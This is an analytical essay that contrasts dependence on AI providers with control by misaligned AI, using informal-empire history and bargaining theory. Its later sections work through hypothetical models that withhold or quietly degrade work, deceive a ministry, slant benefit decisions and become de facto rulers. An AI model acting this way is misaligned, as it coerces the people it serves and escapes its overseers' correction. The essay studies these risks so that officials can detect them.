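# Dependence on AI providers and control by misaligned AI: telling the two apart

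## Informal empire and the two dangers it is used to describe

Informal empire is an outside power's lasting influence over the policies of a formally independent country, held through credit, trade, legal privilege and the threat of force. Historians developed the term mainly to describe nineteenth-century Britain, whose merchants, bankers and diplomats had great influence in countries such as Argentina and Siam that never became British colonies. Writers on artificial intelligence now also draw on imperial history, some to describe the danger from companies that make AI systems and the governments whose laws bind those companies, and others to describe the danger from AI systems that might pursue their own aims. A country that relies heavily on AI could face either danger, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

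### What the historians mean

Gallagher and Robinson (1953) made the idea of informal empire influential with *The Imperialism of Free Trade*. They complained that historians of the British Empire had studied only its colonies, which was like judging an iceberg by the part above the water. As part of their evidence, they cited the roughly £1.19 billion in credit that Britain built up abroad between 1815 and 1880, no more than a sixth of it in the formal empire.

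Britain usually began with a treaty of free trade and friendship, which it agreed with a weaker state or imposed on it. In 1810, after the British navy had carried the Portuguese royal family to safety in Brazil, the British envoy there obtained a treaty that taxed British imports more lightly than goods from Portugal itself, with no expiry date. Once an economy depended on foreign trade, the classes who profited from it worked in local politics to keep conditions as the foreigners liked them, so Britain seldom had to intervene. Britain also used geography to make states dependent. It did not formally govern the Boer republics of southern Africa between 1852 and 1877, but it kept them away from the coast so that they relied on British ports.

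Gallagher and Robinson thought informal empire differed from ordinary colonial rule only in degree. They described British policy as extending control "informally if possible and formally if necessary". They also recorded failures, including one in the United States, where heavy dependence on British trade did not by itself give Britain control. British business turned the cotton South into something like a colonial economy, but the industrial states still won their tariffs because the country was too strong for Britain to coerce.

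Attard's *Informal Empire* calls the concept a key term that has always been contentious. The historian Martin Lynn thought that Gallagher and Robinson had exaggerated, because trade and investment stayed limited in many regions and local governments were good at keeping them that way.

Barton and Bennett (2010), in *Forestry as Foreign Policy*, set a stricter test. They wrote about teak, which British elites wanted for the navy. India and Burma could not supply enough, so Britain looked to the forests of northern Siam. They define informal empire as existing where business and political elites deliberately set out to control land, resources or people abroad, and succeed. Under their test, a historian who uses the term has to show that one nation's elite or government exercised legal control outside its own territory (through consular courts, for instance), dominated the other country's economy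 in practice, and could strongly influence the policies there that mattered to it.

In this definition, the controlling party is human and is trying to control. Gallagher and Robinson left more room for influence that nobody fully directed. They attributed the fall of General Rosas in Argentina, whose ambitions had led to the closing of the River Plate to trade, more to the pull of British commerce than to anything the British government did. But neither account treats the thing supplied, such as a railway or a loan, as the ruler. Applying the term "informal empire" to rule by AI systems therefore extends it. The extension may be reasonable, but it needs an argument that the AI system is comparable to the elite rather than to the railway or the loan.

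### Providers, home states and misaligned AI

A provider is a company that develops an AI model or sells access to one. Many customers use a model by sending requests to computers that the provider runs or rents, without having their own copy. The provider can change the model, raise the price or close the account. The provider's home state is the government whose law binds it, and that government may be able to order it to do any of these things. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so others can run it without asking.

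A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A model that makes arithmetic mistakes is not misaligned in this sense, because the mistakes don't serve any aim of the model's. A model that a company trained to favour its own products is not misaligned either, because the aim is the company's and the company intended it, even though customers would object.

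In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales reviews the argument that a system might acquire aims that nobody wanted. On this argument, some AI systems will choose actions because those actions promote a goal. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so systems with quite different goals might all try to get them. And researchers have not solved the technical problems involved in making sure that a system's goals include respect for people. Bales does not find this argument decisive. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

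These definitions give two threat models, or accounts of who might do harm and how. In both, somebody needs an AI service and would suffer without it.

| | Leverage of a provider or home state | Leverage of a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whose aims the pressure serves | Those of the company's owners and managers, or of officials in its home state | Those of the AI system, which its developers would reject if they knew of them |
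| Place of the AI model | The thing supplied, as credit was in the nineteenth century | The party that sets the terms |
| Typical move | Threaten to close the account, raise the price or change what the model will do | Withhold, slow or slant the work, or threaten to |
| Position of the provider | It holds the leverage, or obeys the state that holds it | It has lost control of its own product, and may not know it |

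A dependent country can have great trouble telling dependence on an AI provider from control by a misaligned AI. In both cases the minister still signs the decisions and parliament can still pass any law, but the country has fewer decisions it can realistically make. Inkstick's *In the Data Age, Digital Sovereignty Is a Decolonization Project* makes a similar complaint about data. A country keeps its data-protection law, but the law loses its effect because the data also falls under a foreign jurisdiction, in what amounts to a "silent surrender" of control. The claim is sweeping, but it fits the pattern Gallagher and Robinson described, which would look much the same if the outside party were an AI system.

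The two dangers also have overlapping symptoms. Suppose the model that drafts a finance ministry's briefings starts to argue against a tax on data centres. Officials would read the same text whether the company had instructed the model to oppose the tax, the company's home state had pressured the company, the model had an aim of its own that more data centres would serve, or the tax was a bad idea.

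### An argument with a premise missing

In a hypothetical case, a ministry of labour assesses every claim for unemployment benefit with a model run by a foreign company. The ministry has laid off its human assessors, no other supplier's model works with its records, and a week without the service would leave claimants unpaid. Someone argues that the ministry cannot work without the model, so AI controls the ministry.

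The premise may well be true, and the conclusion does not follow from it. What is missing is the premise that the AI system itself decides whether and on what terms the ministry gets the service, that it does so for aims of its own, and that nobody else in the chain can overrule it. If the company's managers make those decisions, the same dependence supports the conclusion that the company controls the ministry. If the home state can give the company orders, it supports a conclusion about the home state. It is also possible that nobody is in a position to use the ministry's need, in which case the ministry has a fragile payment system and no master. (How much pressure the need would support, in anybody's hands, is a further matter of measurement.)

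The argument seems stronger than it is because "AI" refers to a product in the premise and an agent in the conclusion. Bales finds a similar shift in meaning in a simple argument for AI takeover. Power can mean the capacity to do things, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer becomes richer, and patients become healthier. Power can also mean power over somebody, and when that power is illegitimate, the other party loses. Someone who argues that AI will gain the capacity to do a great deal, and that people must therefore lose power, has switched from the first sense to the second without explaining how one leads to the other.

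We also can't infer that whatever control there is belongs to the company just because it owns the model. The company must be able to detect what the model is doing and stop it, because Barton and Bennett's test depends on what a party could do in practice, not on legal ownership.

### Two uses of imperial history

Critics of technology companies use this history to argue that present-day firms, backed by a powerful state, hold a kind of imperial power. Kwet, in *Digital colonialism*, compares the ports and railways that European powers built in their colonies with the undersea cables that American companies now own or lease and the server farms they run, which hold other countries' data. He argues that the aim and the result are to keep poorer countries in "permanent dependency". His most useful point here is that cloud services create dependence by making the rights that came with free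 software of little use. Those rights let users run and alter a program for themselves, but a cloud service runs on the company's computers. His main example is South African education, where Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the nine provincial departments and a large staff of trainers teaching teachers to use its products. The title of a later paper, *Digital Colonialism and Infrastructure-as-Debt* (Kwet, 2022), likens infrastructure to lending.

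According to the Oxford School of Global and Area Studies' *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, Chinese firms often build Africa's infrastructure while American companies largely control the platforms and software, so a single African ministry may depend on providers from both countries. Kwet is certain that American corporations and the American state together hold the power, but that is too simple, at least for Africa.

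The journalist Karen Hao made the comparison famous with *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about OpenAI. In The Diplomat's *Why AI Companies Are Modern-Day Empires* (2025), she lists the features AI companies share with empires: they claim resources that are not theirs, above all people's data; they exploit a great deal of badly paid labour; and they control the production of knowledge. On the last point, she told Bianet in *Behind the scenes of the Empire of AI* that the companies had hired most of the top AI researchers. She wants readers to see the companies as political agents as well as businesses. Most of her list is about what an empire takes, whereas historians use "informal empire" to mean an outsider steering a government that stays in office. A company could do everything Hao describes without steering a government. Kwet's account is closer to the historians' sense. Both writers describe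 empires made up of people, and neither account requires software to have aims.

Writers on AI takeover compare the AI system itself to a conqueror. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, makes this comparison in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he and his local allies took the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand men, had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Kokotajlo infers that a small force with somewhat better technology and cunning can occasionally take over a large part of the world. He therefore considers a takeover by an AI system of modest means less implausible than many people suppose.

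The conquerors sometimes ruled through a government that still formally existed. Cortés held the Aztec emperor hostage in his palace and governed through him, and the Spanish in Peru ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca, until he escaped and rebelled. Kokotajlo imagines AI advisers becoming the real rulers in a similar way, while the humans who obey them suppress those who don't.

Readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. One pointed out that until the late nineteenth century, Europeans failed to subdue African states, whose people had immunity to Old World diseases. Kokotajlo first conceded that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. His best reply is Afonso's campaigns, which involved no plague. But even if he is right about why the conquistadors won, the cases are evidence only about how much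 strength a hostile newcomer needs. They don't show whether an AI system will be hostile, because people build AI systems and rent their services, whereas Cortés came from Spain with his own ambitions and the Aztecs had neither made nor hired him.

A longer catalogue of precedents from January 2026 covers thirteen ways in which superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could go wrong. One of its cases is the East India Company, which began as a trading firm and ended up taxing and governing much of India. The catalogue compares it to AI systems that people bring in to run logistics or finance and that gradually come to govern. The case is a good example of control shifting without a coup, but it involves a company, so Kwet could use it unaltered. The catalogue also lists Sam Altman's return as chief executive of OpenAI in November 2023, within five days of his removal by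 the board, after pressure from staff and investors. The entry treats this as a preview of an AI system too embedded to remove, but the leverage belonged to Altman and his backers, and the models OpenAI sold had no part in it.

### Rule by people and rule by AI

The outcome for a whole society depends on whether people or AI systems take control, though a claimant whose benefit has stopped may not care whether a company or a machine stopped it. Bales gives the clearest account of the difference. He separates a group of people using AI to seize power over everyone else from AI systems seizing it themselves, and distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination is being subject to somebody's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the means to make a decent life, such as food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement, in his special sense, is humanity as a whole losing its influence over the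 decisions that shape civilisation.

A company or government with enough leverage could dominate and incapacitate nearly everyone, but it could not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, because even a single dictator's whims are a human influence on events. Only rule by AI systems would disenfranchise humanity. Bales mostly declines to say which outcome is worse, and he remarks that a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it. He does point out that people who care whether humanity survives now make many important decisions, and that if systems without that concern made them instead, humanity would lose a protection against extinction.

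Not every misaligned AI would go that far. Bales argues that a system would have reason to take control of civilisation only if it had broad goals that spanned long periods and required vast resources. If the only goal of the model in the labour ministry were to avoid replacement, it might skew the ministry's procurement decisions for years and leave everything else alone. An AI system would then dominate the ministry, but humanity would still run its own affairs.

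Bales comes closest to discussing informal empire when he asks whether AI systems would use force. Force invites retaliation, and people could call on other AI systems for help, so trade might be a safer way for an AI system to get what it wanted. It could then apply economic pressure, as critics accuse the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank) and China's Belt and Road Initiative of doing. Bales adds that it is then harder to argue that AI would disempower humans, because one has to explain how trade would take power away from them.

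The route also requires that the AI system have something to gain from people. It has to be capable enough to exert power over them, but not so capable that their labour is worthless to it and their resistance harmless. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. Britain was in an equivalent position throughout the nineteenth century. It wanted trade with China, so it propped up the weakened government in Peking when it might have pressed for further concessions, as Gallagher and Robinson record. An AI system that had no use for human labour and could not be harmed by human resistance would have no such reason to support a dependent government, so describing it would require a different historical comparison.

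## Finding out who holds the leverage

Officials who agree that a ministry can't work without a foreign company's model may still disagree about who could take advantage of that. Between 1945 and 1988, economists and social scientists developed much of the relevant theory, which explains how one party's need gives another party power. They were writing about people, firms and states, but their reasoning also applies to AI as long as we ask in each case whether the AI system is one of the parties or the thing supplied.

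### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, criticised sociologists for ranking the members of a community by how much power they had. The same person can dominate one neighbour and obey another, so "X has power" is an empty statement unless we say over whom. In his theory, B depends on A if B wants something that A can help or hinder B in getting, and A's power over B equals that dependence (Pab = Dba). Dependence usually runs both ways, so B also has power over A (Pba = Dab). Emerson called the difference, Pab − Pba, A's power advantage.

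B's dependence on A rises with how much B cares about the goal and falls with how easily B can reach it without A. Any estimate has to include what B would give up by going elsewhere. A home builder depends more on a loan agency when he wants the house more, and less when more of the other agencies will lend to him. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. This power is a potential, and an observer sees it only when A demands something that B does not want to do. A lender may have great power over a borrower without ever having asked for anything, and a borrower who does what the lender asks may have meant to do it anyway.

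Emerson reported two experiments in which people conformed more to a group when they had more invested in it and less when other groups would accept them. These experiments are thin support for applying the theory to ministries and software companies. The theory is useful here mostly because we have to name both parties in the relation to apply it.

The economist Albert Hirschman had applied a similar idea to states in his 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. If stopping trade would do one country little harm and its trading partner a great deal, the first country's government can ask for something in return for letting the trade continue. Hirschman thought this leverage could arise without anyone planning it. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (Wagner, 1988) quotes a passage in which he traced Germany's trade with central and southeastern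 Europe in the 1930s to a time before Hitler took office, when Germany was a debtor with a weak currency and turned to countries in the same position. He thought that ordinary trade between large and small countries always contained the potential for power. Likewise, an AI provider could gain leverage over a ministry just by selling it a good product for ten years.

Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, proposed a way to measure such power. Other writers had proposed measuring A's power by the changes A could cause in B's behaviour. Harsanyi argued that a measure also needs two costs. B's cost of refusing measures the strength of A's power, and A's cost of acquiring or using that power measures what he called the costs of A's power. If one government gets a concession with a telephone call and another gets the same concession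 by giving up its largest export market, their power would be equal if measured only by results. Harsanyi used game theory to develop a separate measure for cases where both sides can press each other.

In *Power and Social Exchange* (1978), Baldwin used Harsanyi's idea to criticise the common description of power as making people act against their will. He wrote that asking whether somebody is willing to do something is like asking whether General Motors is willing to supply a car, because nobody can answer before hearing the price. So we learn little from the remark that a ministry "could always refuse" until somebody works out what it would lose by refusing.

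The main objection to Hirschman comes from Wagner, who used bargaining theory to show that unequal dependence does not by itself give the less dependent side political influence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider could threaten to leave in order to get either a higher price or the repeal of a tax, and that the repeal would cost the country $30 million. If the repeal is worth $50 million to the provider, both sides would prefer it to a price rise of $40 million. If it is worth only $20 million to the provider, both would prefer a price rise of $25 million, and the tax stays. The provider therefore seeks the political concession only if the concession is worth more to it than to the country, however unequal the dependence. Wagner concluded that a large state whose tariffs already get it the most it can from its trade cannot also use that trade to gain political influence.

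Wagner's objection is sound under the assumptions he acknowledged, that both parties know the stakes and can bargain freely. A long fixed-price contract prevents a provider from charging more, which would leave it with only non-financial demands to make. An AI system with its own aims might have no way of collecting money, so Wagner's argument may apply less to a model than to a company. Wagner notes that Hirschman, in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), also came to doubt that the political effect of trade was as large as his earlier book had implied, though for other reasons. The degree of dependence limits how much someone can extract, but whether they try and what they ask for depend on their aims.

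### Five questions

A party's dependence on a service is what it would lose if the service stopped, after allowing for its fallback, meaning whatever it could use instead (another supplier, an older model or human work). Leverage is the ability to change what a dependent party does by threatening to withdraw or alter something it needs. A party holds the leverage if it can withdraw or alter the service, its own aims determine how it uses that ability, and nobody else in the chain can overrule it.

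1. What would the dependent party lose, and how soon could it replace it?
2. Who can withdraw or alter the service, in law and in practice?
3. Whose aims does the demand serve?
4. Who can replace or overrule the supposed holder?
5. What happens if the dependent party refuses?

This order saves work because if the loss would be trivial, it hardly matters who could inflict it. Refusing comes last because finding out what happens can be damaging.

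To estimate what a ministry would lose without its model, an investigator can examine past outages or ask the ministry to run one office without the model for a week. A dated quotation from a second supplier is better evidence of replacement time than an official's guess, and so is a count of the staff who still know how to assess a claim by hand. Earlier purchases also matter. Eichengreen, writing for interest.co.nz, recalls that Hirschman described a "supply effect", in which a country becomes less vulnerable to foreign influence by using trade to build up stocks and moving its business to reliable partners. A ministry can similarly reduce its dependence by keeping its records in a format other suppliers can read.

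Leverage depends partly on who can withdraw or alter the model. The contract's termination clauses and the export and sanctions laws of the provider's home state determine when the model can legally be withdrawn. Practical control depends on whose machines run the model, who can log in and switch it off, and who can change it without the ministry noticing. If the ministry runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer may stop issuing updates but can't take the model away. An AI system has no contractual right to stop work, so an investigator has to find out whether it could in fact stop, slow down or change its output without anybody's approval. The encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Power* distinguishes the bases of power, which are the resources A possesses and B needs, from the means, which are the ways A uses those resources. A provider may hold the resources while its model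 has some of the means of using them.

A model's aims are easier to identify in a case where the interests of the parties who might benefit diverge. Asking only who benefits is a weak test, because several parties benefit from almost any demand. Officials could ask the model that argued against a tax on data centres about two other taxes, one on the provider's data centres and one on only its competitors. If the model opposed the first and supported the second, its advice would match the provider's interest. If it opposed both, the provider's interest alone would not explain the advice, and the officials would then want answers from another company's model and from an economist. Internal documents can show whether the provider intended the slant. Without them, officials often can't tell whether the company trained the model to favour it or the model picked up the habit by accident.

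Someone who could in theory overrule the supposed holder of leverage may never have tried. Strong evidence that it can be done is a case where somebody did it, such as when a court ordered a company to restore a service and the company complied, or when a provider replaced a faulty model with the previous version and somebody recorded how many hours it took. To overrule a model, a provider has to know what the model is doing, want to stop it, and be able to stop it without relying on that model, and an organisation chart can't establish any of these.

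Refusing a small demand can reveal who is behind it, because the threatener may then have to show that the threat is credible. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, described a threat as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the outcome or punish. Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener too, so the victim has reason to doubt it. Ellsberg listed four ways to overcome this doubt. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or appear irrational (or be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was). After a ministry refuses, the company's sales director may call, or the home state's ambassador may. If instead the quality of the model's work falls and the provider's engineers are as puzzled as the ministry,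 the model itself may be behind the demand.

If nothing happens after a refusal, the investigator learns less. The threat may have been a bluff, or enforcing the demand may not have been worthwhile that day. Considering only what the provider would gain or lose from that one ministry can also mislead, because *Factors of extortion scenarios* includes a threat's effect on other people who are watching. A provider might punish one small ministry at a loss to impress its larger customers. Smooth compliance is ambiguous too. Emerson described "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values until the stronger party's demands no longer hurt. A ministry that has come to want whatever its provider wants won't resist, but it is still as dependent as before.

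### When the answers conflict

The answers will often be different parties. When the law gives control to one party but another has it in practice, the second holds the leverage, as in Barton and Bennett's test. A court may forbid a provider to close an account, but if the provider's engineers could close it tonight and the court would need six weeks to reopen it, the provider has leverage for those six weeks.

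Suppose a provider suspends the ministry's account because its home state ordered it to. The state holds the leverage, because the suspension serves the state's aims and the state can punish the provider for disobeying. Economists would call the state the principal, the party for whom another works, and the provider its agent, which does the work but may have aims of its own. If the provider could have refused without serious consequences but complied because the order suited it, both hold the leverage.

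An AI system's aims may be behind a demand even though the provider can still overrule the system. In that case, the system has leverage at most until the provider steps in. If the provider's managers learn that the model is steering ministries towards larger contracts and let it continue because they like the revenue, they have adopted the model's aim, and the provider holds the leverage. If they don't know, the model keeps its influence until they find out.

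Evidence about aims will often be missing. Whoever can withdraw the service may not be behind the demand, and assuming otherwise leads people to blame a company for its government's policy, or a model for its company's. It is better to leave the verdict at "the provider or its home state" and say which further fact would decide between them. If a harmful pattern turns out to serve nobody's aims, it is a defect to repair, and nobody is using it as leverage.

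### A ministry with invented figures

A rough formula for the loss combines what the service is worth, what the fallback is worth and the time it takes to change over:

Loss = (daily value of the service − daily value of the fallback) × days to replace + switching cost

Every figure in this example is invented. The labour ministry values the model's work at $2.0 million a day. If the service stopped, temporary staff with paper forms would replace $0.5 million of that. Finding another supplier and connecting its model to the ministry's records would take 90 days and cost $15 million. Losing the service would therefore cost the ministry (2.0 − 0.5) × 90 + 15 = $150 million.

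Now the provider demands that the ministry drop a rule on data storage. The ministry puts the chance of a cut-off at 0.6 if it refuses and zero if it complies. Refusing would therefore cost it 0.6 × $150 million = $90 million on average, so it would make concessions worth up to that amount. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that the payoffs resemble those of an ordinary trade, with the two sides negotiating how much the victim concedes to keep the threat from being carried out. The ministry may therefore concede much less than $90 million.

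The most the ministry should concede also depends on how much complying lowers its risk of losing the service. Emerson observed that a weaker party who gives in to one demand remains exposed to the next. If the ministry thinks there is a 0.2 chance of losing the service even after complying, giving in lowers the risk by only 0.4, and the ceiling falls to $60 million.

| Who withdraws the work, and what the ministry can do | Days to replace | Switching cost | Loss | Most it would concede at a 0.6 chance |
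|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider; no other supplier ready | 90 | $15 million | $150 million | $90 million |
| Provider; second supplier ready | 5 | $3 million | $10.5 million | $6.3 million |
| Model; provider restores an older version | 2 | $1 million | $4 million | $2.4 million |

With a second supplier ready, the ministry needs the service as much as before, but the loss from a cut-off falls from $150 million to 1.5 × 5 + 3 = $10.5 million. If dropping the storage rule would cost the country $30 million, even a certain cut-off would not justify dropping it. Without the second supplier, a one-in-five chance of a cut-off would be enough to justify dropping it, because the expected loss would be 0.2 × 150 = $30 million.

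Suppose the ministry's departure would also cost the provider $40 million in profit. If we subtract one side's loss from the other's, in Emerson's manner, the provider has an advantage of $110 million in the first row of the table, and the ministry has an advantage of $29.5 million in the second. This subtraction is crude, because Emerson did not measure power in dollars and Harsanyi thought that pressure in both directions needed its own measure. But it shows that one spare supplier can change which side would lose more.

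The formula treats every day as equally bad, although claimants who have gone unpaid for a month are worse off than those who have waited a day. It also leaves out how ministers feel about risk. A minister facing an election might concede more than $90 million of public money to avoid a 0.6 chance of disaster.

### The same dependence, a different holder

In the last row of the table, the model withholds the work. Perhaps it has an aim that the storage rule obstructs, and it stops processing claims until the ministry drops the rule. The service is still worth $2.0 million a day to the ministry and the fallback $0.5 million. But the provider wants its customer back and can restore an older version in two days for $1 million, so the loss is 1.5 × 2 + 1 = $4 million. The provider can threaten a loss 37 times as large as the model can, even though the ministry's dependence is the same in both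 cases.

The provider is best placed to restore the ministry's service, and it will be on the ministry's side if the model cut the service off, but not if the provider did so itself. The ministry depends heavily on having some model that works with its records, but hardly at all on having this particular one. A measure of how much a country "depends on AI" can't distinguish these two kinds of dependence.

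An open threat from a model is also weaker in one way than a threat from a provider, because the ministry can forward it to the provider. Models have made such threats in staged experiments, but we can't tell from a threat in a transcript how long it would take to replace the model.

The calculation changes if the model hides the withholding. A complete stoppage would be obvious, so the model would have to do slightly worse work than it could. Suppose this lowers the value of the service by $0.3 million a day and nobody notices for 200 days. That costs $60 million, and restoring the older version brings the total to $64 million. The harm is now sixteen times as large, but the model has gained no leverage, because the ministry doesn't know that anyone wants anything from it and so has no reason to change its policy. To get a concession, the model would have to reveal itself or deceive the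 ministry into believing that the storage rule caused the poor results, which would need no threat.

Leverage depends more on whether the ministry can get the model replaced. The older version might share the model's aim. The provider might use the same model to run the software that restores older versions, or its managers might not believe the ministry's complaint. In any of these cases, the ministry would still have to search for a replacement for 90 days and pay $15 million to switch, so the model could threaten it with the same $150 million loss as the provider could. The second supplier helps only if its product is really different. If both companies resell one developer's model, a problem with that model would disable both the service and the fallback. Most of the ways a government can protect itself work by shortening the time it needs to find a replacement.

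### Control without a threat

All of this concerns threats, but a party that operates a service can often get what it wants without making one. Baldwin gives the example of someone who secretly controls the temperature in another person's room. He can turn up the heat to get the other person to take off a sweater, and that person will never know that anyone influenced him. Baldwin counts this as power on a broad definition, although most people would hesitate to call it an exchange.

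A model that assesses benefit claims could do the same kind of thing. If fewer payments would serve its aims, it could refuse claims itself without pressing the ministry to change the rules. Its users have handed it the decisions, much as some debtor states had to accept foreign officials who collected their customs duties directly. A provider could also do this by training the model to refuse more claims, and so could a home state with enough influence over the provider.

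The loss formula doesn't measure this sort of control, because nobody is threatening to stop. This control depends on how many decisions the operator makes, how far it can distort them before somebody notices, and how long it takes to correct them. To use invented figures again, a model that decides 10,000 claims a day and wrongly refuses one in fifty turns away 200 people daily. If auditors check a sample every 90 days, it can turn away 18,000 before the first audit, even though the ministry has conceded nothing and its written policy hasn't changed.

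The five questions still apply, with some changes. Because there is no demand to examine, officials have to look for evidence about aims in which claimants the model tends to refuse and who gains when it does. They can't test what happens when a demand is refused, but they can reverse a batch of decisions and watch whether anyone or anything changes them back. They should also ask whether a person who reviews the model's decisions has enough time and information to disagree with it. A clerk who approves 800 recommendations a day does not have enough time.

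Direct operation and leverage can support each other. Officials who discover the wrongful refusals will want to switch the model off, but each day without a replacement costs them $1.5 million, so they may keep a system they know is slanted until another is ready. A provider that had ordered the slant could use the 90-day wait to bargain. A model acting on its own could do so only if the provider were unable to restore an older version in two days.

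## Who held the leverage in informal empire

When a government defaulted on its foreign debts in the late nineteenth century, its creditors sometimes gained control of its taxes. They then had two kinds of power. They could refuse new loans, and officials who answered to them or to their governments handled the tax revenue. These arrangements left decrees, budgets and membership lists, so it is easier to find out who was in charge than with the looser influence of merchants and ambassadors. Three of the best known are the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, the debt commission and Dual Control in Egypt, and the American customs receivership in the Dominican Republic. The answers to the five questions are different for each.

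### The Ottoman Public Debt Administration

The Ottoman government first borrowed in Europe in 1854, during the Crimean War. In 1875 it announced that it could no longer pay all the interest, and European investors stopped lending to it shortly before a war with Russia. The government turned to the bankers of Galata, the financial district of Constantinople. In 1879 it let them collect six taxes to recover what they had lent, and the foreign bondholders protested that local lenders were being repaid first. In December 1881 the Sultan issued the Decree of Muharrem, which cut the debt by nearly half and assigned a group of revenues to a council of creditors, including the taxes on salt, tobacco, spirits, stamps, fish and silk.

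Bondholders' associations and banks chose most of the delegates, who represented investors in the main European countries and in the empire. The Ottoman government sent a commissioner, who could speak but not vote. The Administration employed thousands of people, most of them Ottoman subjects, to collect its taxes. It leased the tobacco monopoly to a company called the Régie, which kept its own guards to catch smugglers.

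By 1914 the Administration handled about half of the state's income, or about 14 million of 28.2 million liras according to the June estimates given in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The creditors kept only part of this. The British Admiralty's *A handbook of Turkey in Europe* (1917) explains that the government had used the Administration to reassure foreigners who lent to it after 1881, so the council also collected a large revenue on the government's behalf. From 1903 the treasury was also entitled to 75 per cent of the Administration's annual surplus, which helped to pay for the Baghdad Railway. The Ottoman government had therefore chosen to depend more on the council, because lenders trusted the council's collectors more than the government's.

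Birdal, in *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt*, argues against both nationalists who see the Ottoman Public Debt Administration only as a tool of European imperialism and liberals who see it only as a reformer. It protected the interests of the countries that had seats on it, but it also brought new techniques to the industries it taxed and made them more productive. It could do both because creditors who were repaid from the silk tax, for example, benefited from a healthy silk industry. Foreign investment and trade also grew strongly in the 1890s.

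Bondholders and governments had different aims for this leverage. The bondholders wanted their interest paid, while governments had other goals, and the two conflicted over customs duties. Under its commercial treaties, the Ottoman Empire could not raise its tariff without the consent of the European powers. In 1914, when its treasury badly needed money, the empire asked for an increase of four percentage points. France and Russia agreed conditionally, as 1914-1918-online recounts, but Britain and Germany blocked the increase because they had tied their consent to the dispute over the Baghdad Railway. Blocking it had no obvious benefit for bondholders, who usually want a debtor to collect more revenue. According to Birdal, Adam Block, who represented the British and Belgian bondholders in the Administration, complained about the "fetters" that the trade treaties put on the Ottoman state.

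Governments could also change who sat on the bondholders' council. According to the Admiralty's handbook, delegates from the Allied countries stopped taking part during the First World War, and the German, Austro-Hungarian and Dutch delegates carried on with the Turkish government's commissioner. After the Allies won, the Treaty of Lausanne excluded the delegates of the German, Austrian and Hungarian bondholders. A minister told the House of Commons that the treaty did not affect the council's rights to its Turkish revenues (Hansard, 1924), but those rights meant little by then because the new Turkish republic collected its own taxes. A 1928 settlement left a debt council in Paris to receive payments.

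The council held the leverage over the taxes it collected, and the European governments held it over the tariff. The Ottoman government could escape either form of leverage only when the European governments were too busy fighting one another to act together.

### Egypt from 1876 to 1882

Egypt was formally an Ottoman province with its own ruler, the Khedive Ismail, who suspended payments on his debts in April 1876. A month later he set up the Caisse de la Dette Publique, a commission that received the taxes of certain provinces, the customs duties and some other revenues on behalf of the creditors. Egyptian officials still collected the money, but they paid it to the Caisse instead of the treasury. France, Austria and Italy nominated commissioners, but the British government refused to because it did not want responsibility for a private debt.

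The bondholders then sent their own negotiators, the British politician George Goschen and the French banker Edmond Joubert. Under the settlement they reached in November 1876, a British controller would supervise Egypt's revenue and a French one its spending, an arrangement known as the Dual Control. Goschen picked the British commissioner who finally joined the Caisse in 1877, a young officer called Evelyn Baring. Up to this point, the bondholders, not the government in London, ran the British side of the arrangement.

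In 1878 Khedive Ismail of Egypt accepted a cabinet with a British finance minister and a French minister of public works, but in April 1879 he dismissed them and announced his own financial plan. Germany protested, and Britain and France pressed the Sultan, who deposed Ismail by the end of June. No association of bondholders could have arranged his removal. When Britain and France restored their Dual Control over Egypt's finances later that year, Egypt had to promise not to dismiss the controllers without their governments' consent. In 1880 the Law of Liquidation cut the interest on the main debt to 4 per cent and divided the state's revenue roughly in half between the creditors and the Egyptian government.

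Egyptian officers and notables then demanded that their assembly vote on the half of the budget not pledged to the debt. The controllers objected. Britain bombarded Alexandria in July 1882, defeated the Egyptian army in September and stayed. The French parliament had refused to pay for an expedition, and a few months later the Dual Control ended and France lost its controller. Control had passed from the bondholders' negotiators to the British and French governments, and then to Britain alone.

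The Caisse survived the occupation and could still obstruct Britain. In 1896 most of its commissioners released £500,000 from the reserve for a military campaign in the Sudan, over the objections of the French and Russian members. The courts that heard disputes between Egypt and foreigners ordered Egypt to pay the money back. Egypt did, and Britain supplied the funds for the campaign instead. The episode is good evidence on the fourth question because the courts overruled the occupying power, though this mattered little to Britain, which had money of its own.

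### The Dominican customs receivership

In the 1890s a New York firm, the San Domingo Improvement Company, took over the Dominican Republic's foreign debt and the collection of its customs duties. The Dominican government removed the firm's collectors in 1901. After an arbitration in 1904, the company's agent took charge of the customs house at Puerto Plata, and European creditors complained that their security was disappearing. Theodore Roosevelt, the American president, feared that European warships would come to collect the debts. In December 1904 he announced the policy later called the Roosevelt Corollary, under which the United States might police Latin America so that Europeans would have no reason to.

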